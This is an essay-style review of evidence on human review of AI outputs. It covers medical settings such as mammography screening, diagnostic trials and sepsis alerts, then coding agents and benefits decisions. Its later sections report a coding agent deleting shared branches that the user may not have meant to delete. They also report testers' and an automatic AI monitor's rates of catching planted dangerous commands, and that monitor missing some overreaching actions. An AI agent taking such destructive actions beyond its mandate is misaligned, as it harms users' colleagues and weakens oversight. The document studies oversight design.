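Bauer's paper, published in September 2026, models a way for a company to prove that capable people review its work. The "penalty" in the model is a sum that the company promises by contract to pay when its work fails, not a regulator's fine. For example, a hospital that pays a company to read scans with AI may want to be sure that capable radiologists check the results. If they do, the company can afford to promise a large payment for each missed tumour. If the radiologists only sign the results without checking them, the company would have to pay too often. The promise is therefore better evidence of real review than a training certificate.

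The payment has to be larger than the loss, because the hospital can't prove every failure. Let *θ* be the chance of proving one with independent checks, and *s* the share of that chance lost because the checks rely on the same underlying AI model and miss the same errors. To cover the hospital's losses on average, the payment must be at least this many times the loss:

1 / (*θ*(1 − *s*))

If *θ* is 85% and *s* is 40%, the multiple is about 1.96, so a $100,000 loss calls for a promise of about $196,000.

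Courts might not enforce such a promise. In the model, American courts enforce payment only up to the amount of the loss. Since 2015, English courts have allowed larger payments if they are not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable human reviewers would count as such an interest only if the promise is large enough to distinguish real reviewers from nominal ones. This makes the argument circular, because courts enforce large promises only if they work, and they work only if companies expect courts to enforce them.

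Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that companies expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough. For England, the average multiple that courts then enforce is

1 + 3 × *F*(*m*)

The 3 comes from a dispute in which English courts accepted a default interest rate of four times the normal rate. A promise is therefore worth four times the loss if a court accepts it, and only the loss otherwise.

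The multiple rises if companies start by expecting more than about 1.77 and falls if they expect less. If they expect 2, it is large enough in 46% of cases, and courts enforce about 2.4 on average. Companies then expect more, and the multiple climbs to 4. If they start by expecting 1.6, it is large enough in only 8% of cases, and courts enforce about 1.2 on average. The multiple then falls to 1, where no promise can identify a company with real reviewers.

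On these assumptions, penalties in England can reach four times the loss and keep oversight real, as long as expectations stay above the tipping point. An insurance shortage could push expectations below it. If companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three or more of the model's time periods, penalties fall to the amount of the loss and stay there even after insurance returns. A shortage of one period has no lasting effect.

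The weakest assumption is about courts. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human review as an interest of this kind, and the figure of four times the loss comes from a single dispute over interest. With other plausible figures, the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2. It disappears if courts enforce only the multiple that companies expect, instead of the full four, when they accept a promise. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that doesn't show how judges will behave. Bauer also runs a firm that sells compliance advice, which the paper discloses.

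For medicine, the model should also include the chance that a human changes a correct AI output to a wrong one, not only the chance that the human corrects an AI failure. A promise to pay only for missed tumours would encourage false alarms, as would stricter liability for developers.

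## Arrangements that change how well people review

Laws that require a human reviewer rarely specify which cases the reviewer should check most carefully, or whether the reviewer should see the machine's answer before or after forming a view. Hospitals and software makers have to decide, and their choices can change how many errors get through. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where a randomised trial followed women for two years. Support for other arrangements comes from observational studies of live use, or from experiments in which doctors worked on written cases and stored images.

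### Two readers only where the risk is high

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select which scans need a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). For a randomly chosen half of the women, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

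The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had looked through the images and switched the marks on. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The other half of the women had two readers and no AI.

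| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The 83 extra recalls found 76 more cancers, a very high yield. Radiologists did 44% less reading, as in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues). The drop in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, could rule out an increase of more than about 18%, below the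 20% limit the team had set in advance.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within the two years. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet screening with AI found 76 more, while only 11 fewer turned up later. Finding an aggressive tumour that early could save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. Fifty-three of the extra cancers were invasive. The other 23 had not spread beyond where they started, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade tumours of this kind. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

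The arrangement works partly because it assigns the second reader to the scans most likely to show cancer. Lång and colleagues cite studies of past scans in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. In the trial, only 7% of scans scored that high.

The score also affects how suspicious the radiologist is. Hernström and colleagues introduced this effect on purpose and call it a "beneficial bias". If the cancers in the trial were distributed as in the earlier studies, about 8% of women with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the rest. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is 10 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cancer is then about 46% for a woman with a score of 10 and under 1% for a woman with a lower score, so the shadow justifies recalling only the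 first woman.

The radiologists often overrode the score, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group (about 255 of 655). Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled. The study does not report how many of the women in this group who were not recalled had cancer, so the rate of mistaken overrides is unknown.

The main drawback is that about 93% of women lose their second reader. A radiologist who sees a low score may also look less carefully, and in Taib and colleagues' experiment experienced readers overlooked many of the cancers that the software had missed. The Swedish result suggests that the gains at least offset such losses overall. But the trial used one AI product and one make of scanner, and one hospital unit did all the reading, mostly with very experienced staff. It also tested the score, the marks and the division of labour together,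 so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the bar for starting "rather low", because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Making that connection was one of the slow steps for the English hospitals that bought chest-scan tools.

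### A challenge after the radiologist has decided

Germany's PRAIM study tested software that mostly displays nothing until the radiologist has reached a decision. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. At least one of them used it for 260,739 women.

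The viewer's "safety net" covered the scans that the software rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read each scan without seeing that rating. An alert appeared only if the radiologist called the scan normal. It outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to either change the decision or reject the alert.

| Safety net, among 260,739 women | Number |
|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
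| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

An alert appeared on about one scan in 117, and radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Radiologists then met to review the accepted cases and decided against a recall in about half. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14% of all recalled women in the AI group.

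Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have caught some of them. But the claim fits the overall result. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women.

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, which could reflect excellent or rather poor review, depending on how many of the 1,156 alerts they dismissed were correct. The researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women whose alerts were dismissed had cancer. If 2% did, radiologists wrongly rejected about 10% of the correct alerts, and if 10% did, they wrongly rejected 36%.

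PRAIM was also not randomised, and the way radiologists chose which scans to read with AI could have biased its results. The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the list before opening a scan. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom. Scans read without AI were therefore more likely to contain cancer. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and several checks gave similar results. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

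Other screening studies have used the AI as an extra reader that sends cases to a meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which a scan with a high enough AI score went to the meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. Neither radiologist had seen the score. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added AI after the usual two readers in Hungary and estimated that it could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. This arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the first readers, but it saves them no time.

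### Judging first or seeing the AI first

The German radiologists judged each scan before the safety net could flag a disagreement. Judging first seems safer, and mock jurors were also more lenient when a radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. The one randomised comparison with a language model supports judging first less strongly.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six of the difficult written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. Some physicians saw an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before answering. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them. The system was also meant to produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with the evidence for and against each.

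| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved these decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

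Both groups did better than Goh and colleagues' physicians, who gained almost nothing from GPT-4 on the same cases. The structured comparison may explain the difference, but the later participants also had more experience with such tools. The 75% figure comes from the first answers of the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, not from a separate group without AI, so part of their improvement may be due to a second look at the case.

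The order also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when they were already in the conversation, and 3% of the time when they were not. This happened even though the model had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A physician could then mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for a second opinion. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), also reports that the system failed to show the comparison in 10% of cases where the physician went first.

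The trial can't show which order is better for catching errors, because the AI was usually right, so any arrangement that moved physicians towards the AI's answer would have raised their scores. In the intensive care simulation, where a third of the advice was dangerous, physicians who had first chosen their own doses stopped most of the dangerous advice, but also a good deal of safe advice.

The best order may therefore depend on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that reviewers who judge first catch 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly override 4% of its correct answers, while those who see the AI first catch 30% and wrongly override 1%. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, judging first leaves errors in 11% of cases and seeing the AI first leaves them in 15%. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, judging first leaves errors in 5.8% of cases and seeing the AI first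 leaves them in 4.5%. In this example, judging first is better only when the tool is wrong more than about 9% of the time, so a hospital that chose an order for a weak tool should reconsider when it buys a better one.

### Telling doctors how reliable the advice is

A hospital can also tell doctors how far to trust an AI's advice. A trial reported in June 2026 tested this with 72 physicians, using information about the AI's accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice. When half of the advice was wrong, physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them.

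The earlier trial in Pakistan also planted errors in half of the recommendations, and those errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. If the two trials' scores are comparable, the cues would recover roughly half of that loss.

The two cues should work differently. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make a doctor generally more or less willing to accept advice, but it can't show which advice is bad. A traffic light can help doctors identify bad advice if red appears more often on wrong advice than on right advice. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is hard to know which one helped.

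A rating that works well in such an experiment could become a nuisance on a ward. Suppose a red light appears on 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, 88% of the red lights are justified, but if only 5% are wrong, just 27% are justified, and doctors would soon learn to ignore red lights as they ignore other alerts. If the rating comes from a model similar to the one making the recommendations, the two may also make the same mistakes, and a green light on wrong advice could make doctors more likely to accept it.

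### Showing advice only where it helps

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident and hindered them when it was uncertain. One response is to train radiologists to combine the predictions with their own judgment better. Another is to ask them to do so only in some cases.

Pranav Rajpurkar presented a version of this idea at a symposium summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). The radiologist reads the scan and indicates how sure they are, and the software compares this with its own confidence score. If the radiologist is unsure and the AI's confidence is high, the radiologist sees the AI's prediction. If the AI's confidence is also low, the prediction stays hidden, because it would add little and might mislead. In the data from the radiologists' experiment, when the clinician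 was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, errors were 10 percentage points lower with AI available. Nobody had yet used the rule to decide what a radiologist sees during real care.

The proposal would also let the software decide alone in cases where it is reliable enough, giving radiologists more time for the rest. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists still read all of them. They made 1,905 recalls from these scans and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with 7 in the AI group as a whole.

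Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI had labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI instead of about the same, and the gain in cancers found would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only with follow-up. Whether to accept 20 missed cancers in order to spare nearly 1,900 women a false alarm is a question of values as well as statistics. Someone would also have to be responsible for those cancers, because no radiologist would have seen the scans.

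The proposal's reliance on the clinician's confidence is a weakness because doctors are often sure and wrong, as the emergency residents were about fractures. A rule that shows advice only to unsure clinicians would do nothing about those errors. PRAIM's safety net, by contrast, interrupts a radiologist who has just called a scan normal, and 204 women had their cancers found after such an interruption. A sensible rule would probably show confident advice both to clinicians who are unsure and to those whose conclusions the software strongly contradicts.

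Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work on withholding some AI recommendations to reduce automation bias. However, a clinician may take a missing recommendation as reassurance, and the approach still needs a trial in live care.

### Sepsis alerts that someone has to answer

Screening radiologists read scans in a quiet room and can call a meeting to discuss a hard case. Nurses and doctors on a ward have less time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the first Epic sepsis model in 2023.

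Clinicians responded very differently to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits, or about 9 per hospital per day. Clinicians opened the system's page and recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours. Of the alerts they assessed, 38% were confirmed as sepsis.

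The timing and number of the alerts probably help to explain this. After feedback from clinicians, the developers changed the version at one hospital so that it raised an alert only after a sign of organ failure. This reduces false alarms but gives less early warning. The model also accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. When more than one alert in three is right, a nurse who checks five in a row has about a 9% chance of finding that all five are false alarms. When only 12% are right, the figure reported for the old Epic model, that chance is 53%.

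*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This comparison was observational, so the difference may not reflect the true benefit of responding promptly. Clinicians may respond fastest to patients with obvious, treatable infections, or on wards with more nurses, and those patients might do better anyway. Clinicians may also hurry to the sickest patients, which would make the true benefit larger than it appears.

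There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which looked beyond diagnostic accuracy. One was a randomised trial of a different alert at a hospital in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of the others. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. But it combined many kinds of alert, so it can't show whether requiring an answer contributed to the lower risk.

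The 89% also doesn't measure the quality of the assessments, because it counts every one that clinicians entered, including any they entered without looking at the patient. Penda's left-in-red rate in Nairobi, which fell after coaching, had the same limitation. But requiring an answer creates a record that a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient.

### Checking the checkers

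Most studies of drug alerts examine only the overrides, and a hospital that audits its own reviewers the same way can be badly misled.

Suppose reviewers accept 9,000 of a tool's outputs and override 1,000. An auditor examines a sample of the overrides and finds that 60% were justified, so the reviewers caught about 600 errors and overrode about 400 correct outputs. The share of errors they caught also depends on how many errors are among the 9,000 accepted outputs, which the override records don't show.

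| Accepted outputs that were wrong | Errors missed | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 77% | 4% |
| 10% | 900 | 40% | 5% |

In breast screening, it is possible to check cases where reviewers agreed with the AI, because a missed cancer is usually found eventually. The Swedish researchers linked their records to the regional cancer registry and identified 82 cancers that the AI-supported process had passed and that were found between screenings. Many other decisions can't be checked this way. If a doctor accepts a slightly wrong dose and the patient recovers slowly, nobody may ever connect the two. For those decisions, an auditor has to pick a random sample of acceptances and review each one without knowing what the software or the first reviewer concluded.

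Random samples contain few errors when the tool is good. If 1% of acceptances are wrong, an auditor who examines 300 will find about three, which is too few to judge a whole department, let alone one doctor. A hospital could learn sooner how often its doctors catch the software's mistakes by planting test cases, such as old mammograms with a proven cancer that the software failed to mark. Most of the Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year, so one planted case in 50 would give at least 100 results for each of them. A radiologist who caught 60 of 100 would have a true catch rate between about 50% and 70%. With only 20 planted cases and 12 catches, the range would be about 36% to 81%.

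Planted cases take time away from real patients, and the hospital must remove each one before anyone acts on it. That is fairly easy with stored images but much harder with a drug order or a sepsis alert, where a false case could send a nurse rushing to a patient unnecessarily. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, or become more careful because they know about them. Greater care would be welcome, but the measured catch rate would then apply only to reviewers who know they are being tested.

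Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals track how often clinicians agree with wrong advice, how often they override advice, how long they spend verifying it and how many outputs nobody deals with. Each measure would have a named person in charge and a preset limit beyond which the hospital restricts or withdraws the tool. They say these are proposals for testing, because there is little evidence that such oversight reduces harm to patients. Experiments have planted errors to measure automation bias, but it is unclear whether planting them in routine care and telling reviewers how they did would make reviewers more likely to catch errors without also making them more likely to override correct advice.

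### What the successful arrangements have in common

The Swedish and German screening programmes and TREWS have the best results from live care, and all three rarely require extra attention. In Sweden the second radiologist read 7% of scans. In Germany the safety net interrupted on fewer than 1%, and TREWS raised about 7 alerts per 100 visits. By contrast, Penda's assistant raised red flags in nearly half of visits at first, and many drug alert systems interrupt all day.

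These arrangements also give the reviewer something specific to check and a way to resolve doubt. The screening software outlines an area of the breast, the radiologist can take the case to a meeting, and further tests settle the question within weeks. The reviewer learns from those results when to trust the software. In the Swedish trial, the increase in cancers found was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from what happened to the women they recalled. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis often doesn't get this feedback.

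In both screening programmes, radiologists looked at the images before the software marked anything on them. This order is less clearly essential, since the Swedish radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did at least as well when the AI gave its assessment first. It probably matters most when the software is often wrong, or when reviewers would otherwise look only at the areas it marks.

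Finally, researchers measured what the people and the software achieved together, counting cancers and deaths as well as clicks. Without counting the cancers found between screenings, researchers could not have known that cutting reading by 44% in the Swedish programme was safe. These shared features are plausible causes of success, but no trial has removed them one at a time to find out which ones matter. Breast screening is also an unusually favourable setting, with one narrow question, trained specialists and no patient waiting in the room.

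## What medicine can and cannot teach about overseeing AI in other high-stakes work

People outside medicine also approve actions that an AI proposes, such as deleting files, stopping a family's benefits, changing a power grid or launching a military strike. Researchers know much less about how well these people review such proposals than about how well doctors do. Findings from medicine can help, but some depend on conditions that are rare in other fields.

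### How the settings differ

Conditions vary within each kind of work, but these are typical:

| Setting | When people learn the right answer | Pace of approvals | Reviewer | Who suffers from an error | Could the reviewer do the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Usually within two or three years | Dozens an hour | Licensed specialist | The patient, sometimes the doctor or hospital | Yes |
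| Software agents | At once if something breaks, perhaps never if data leaks | Dozens or hundreds a day | Anyone with an account | The user, colleagues or customers | Often, but slowly |
| Public benefits | Mainly when someone appeals | Depends on the caseload | Trained official | The claimant | Yes, but slowly |
| Power and water | Soon after a failure, seldom otherwise | Few on a normal day, many in an emergency | Trained operator | The public | Partly |
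| Military strikes | Sometimes never | Few or many, depending on the fighting | Trained officer | People near the target | Partly |

Breast screening does well on most of these features, yet experienced readers still overlooked many cancers that their software had not marked. There is no obvious reason to expect better from a benefits official who has less training and hears about a mistake only if someone appeals. Even medicine's feedback has gaps. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, which found that 16% of the reports described actual harm. The reports don't include how often hospitals used the devices, so nobody can calculate how common harm is.

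In other respects, doctors' experience is a weak guide to overseeing AI outside medicine. Doctors reject good advice partly because they are experts who trust their own judgment, but someone who can't write code may be unable to judge the code an AI writes. So the medical evidence on accepting wrong advice is a stronger warning than the evidence on rejecting correct advice.

The consequences of mistakes also differ between fields. A radiologist who overturns a correct finding may leave a cancer untreated, but a programmer who blocks a harmless command usually loses a minute. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, while a surgeon can't undo an unnecessary operation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's own model, to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's service, and only 0.8% appeared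 to be irreversible.

Most medical studies look at one piece of advice about one patient at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps that are individually harmless but damaging together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Military decisions differ from medical ones even more, because an enemy will try to deceive the software.

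Some direct evidence comes from legal decisions, which resemble benefits work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to judge pretrial cases with and without a computed risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions. Courts can't easily discover such errors, because nobody learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released.

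AI helped more with a task whose answers people could check. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side, but someone must first verify that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The assistant gave citations that reviewers could compare with the court file, much as a doctor can compare a dictated note with a recording.

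### What programmers approve

The most detailed evidence from outside medicine concerns coding agents, because the companies that sell them can record every approval. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software. Until August 2026, it needed the user's permission by default to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97%.

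Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show how good the review is. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automatic check that uses another AI model to judge each action stopped 937 (89%).

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a similar decline in doctors' responses to repeated prompts during colonoscopies.

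The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had no project of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of the requests with the automatic check. It did not report the testers' false-override rate, meaning how often they rejected safe commands. In earlier tests, published in March, the automatic check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted.

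Doctors override most drug alerts and programmers approve most permission requests, probably for the same reason. Dismissing an alert lets a doctor carry on with something they have already decided to do, and approving a request lets work the programmer wants done continue. Alert fatigue therefore seems to transfer from medicine to software, where it leads people to approve requests automatically instead of rejecting them all. Designers can predict what a tired reviewer will do by checking which response lets the work continue.

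Experienced users of AI agents often stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found in February that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic interprets the change in behavior as a move from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the logs don't show how many errors the interruptions prevented.

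Careful people are not careful about everything. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others, so awareness of the danger did not seem to protect them. (They may simply have used agents more.)

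### Checking an AI's answer with time to research it

Programmers might review better if they had more time for each decision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they have minutes instead of seconds (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a language model for about seven minutes and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

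People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its answers. The counts imply that they caught about 38% of the model's wrong answers and overrode about 18% of its right ones, almost the same as the 36% and 19% for doctors judging videos of the gullet. The 38% overstates how many errors people caught on their own, because in 20 of the 72 catches the model switched to the right answer during the conversation.

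Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but were not clearly more accurate overall.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers saw the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half also received the model's list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the model was again right 75% of the time. Altogether, the freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had copied the model's answers.

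Researching the questions also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have found support for one of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. Offering some of them $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. That group is too small to prove that seeing the answer did harm.

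The participants were not experts in these subjects, and the models date from 2023. Still, the result is evidence that time alone won't make people good reviewers. It also suggests that reviewers need evidence against the AI's answer as well as for it, and they may not look for the opposing evidence themselves.

### Four conditions, and a request to delete some files

A reviewer needs more than time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to pay attention and act on their decisions, and intend to reduce the risk. An incident that Anthropic recorded shows what each condition requires in practice.

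A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a project for working on a change. Some branches are on the user's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the shared branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Suppose the command had appeared on the screen with buttons to approve or reject it.

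The user can stop the deletion by clicking "reject", but Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had set a rule that lets certain commands run without a request for approval. Once data is deleted, the user can recover it only if somebody has kept a copy.

Knowledge is harder to provide. The command identifies branches only by a pattern of letters, so the user can't tell which ones it will delete or whether anyone still needs them. A better request might read: "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, including 3 with unfinished work by two colleagues." *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between having a piece of information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The new wording helps with the first two, but to interpret it correctly, the user still has to know that there may be no other copy of the unfinished work.

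How carefully a user reads an approval request depends on how many came before it. The figures from Anthropic's testers suggest that a user will probably approve the fifty-first request of the day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions by its coding agent would have required a person's approval. An automatic reviewer handled them instead and stopped to ask the user about three. A user is much more likely to read three requests carefully than 720.

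The user's motives are mixed, because the user wants a tidy project but colleagues would lose their work. Sterz et al. warn of this kind of conflict when the overseer also uses the system. The software could instead send the request to the two colleagues, who know whether they need the branches and have reason to protect them. But each might leave the decision to the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reports that risk from an exercise on hiring software with two official overseers, so the request should name one person for each branch.

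Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. An overseer without them should bear less of the blame. People seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one.

The four conditions come from philosophy, psychology and law, and nobody has yet shown how well they predict what share of errors a reviewer will catch. They are most useful for finding reviews that can't work. A reviewer who meets all four could still miss errors, especially when the AI is more expert in the subject than the reviewer.

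### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

A person who is right less often than an AI can still improve its results by supplying knowledge the AI lacks, though this advantage shrinks as models learn more. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that many participants had probably answered from their own knowledge when they had it and copied the model's answer when they didn't.

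Without such knowledge, a person who reviews every case may introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. If officials reviewed the decisions with the same accuracy as the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, they would correct about 75 errors and introduce about 1,750. Trained officials should do better. But if they also corrected 75 errors, they would have to overturn fewer than 1 in 130 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

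A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily leave less harm to prevent, either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) imagines an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications. If the share of harmful decisions falls from 4% of 1,000 to 2% of 3,000, their number rises from 40 to 60. The paper adds that people tend to miss rare targets, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI improves.

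An audit uses the same staff time to check a sample of claims more closely. A hundred hours allows 36 seconds for each of the 10,000 claims, or half an hour for each of 200. Half an hour is long enough for an official to phone the claimant and learn facts that the AI never had. If the audit shows that the AI often misreads a certain kind of payslip, the agency can reopen all the claims that include one.

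Limiting what an AI can do means nobody has to judge whether each action is right. In the OpenAI example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed within an area where the agent could change only certain files and had no network access. Claude Code's automatic check similarly skips changes to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.

Some actions can be made reversible with a delay. Instead of deleting files, an AI agent could move them to a folder that empties after 30 days. A benefits agency could keep paying a family for a month after telling them it will stop, which gives the family, who know their own circumstances best, time to object. A delay doesn't help when waiting is dangerous, as it may be during a power grid failure or a battle.

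The remaining option is for the AI to escalate uncertain cases to a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an AI that is confidently wrong won't escalate, so Claude Code also returns to manual approval when the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

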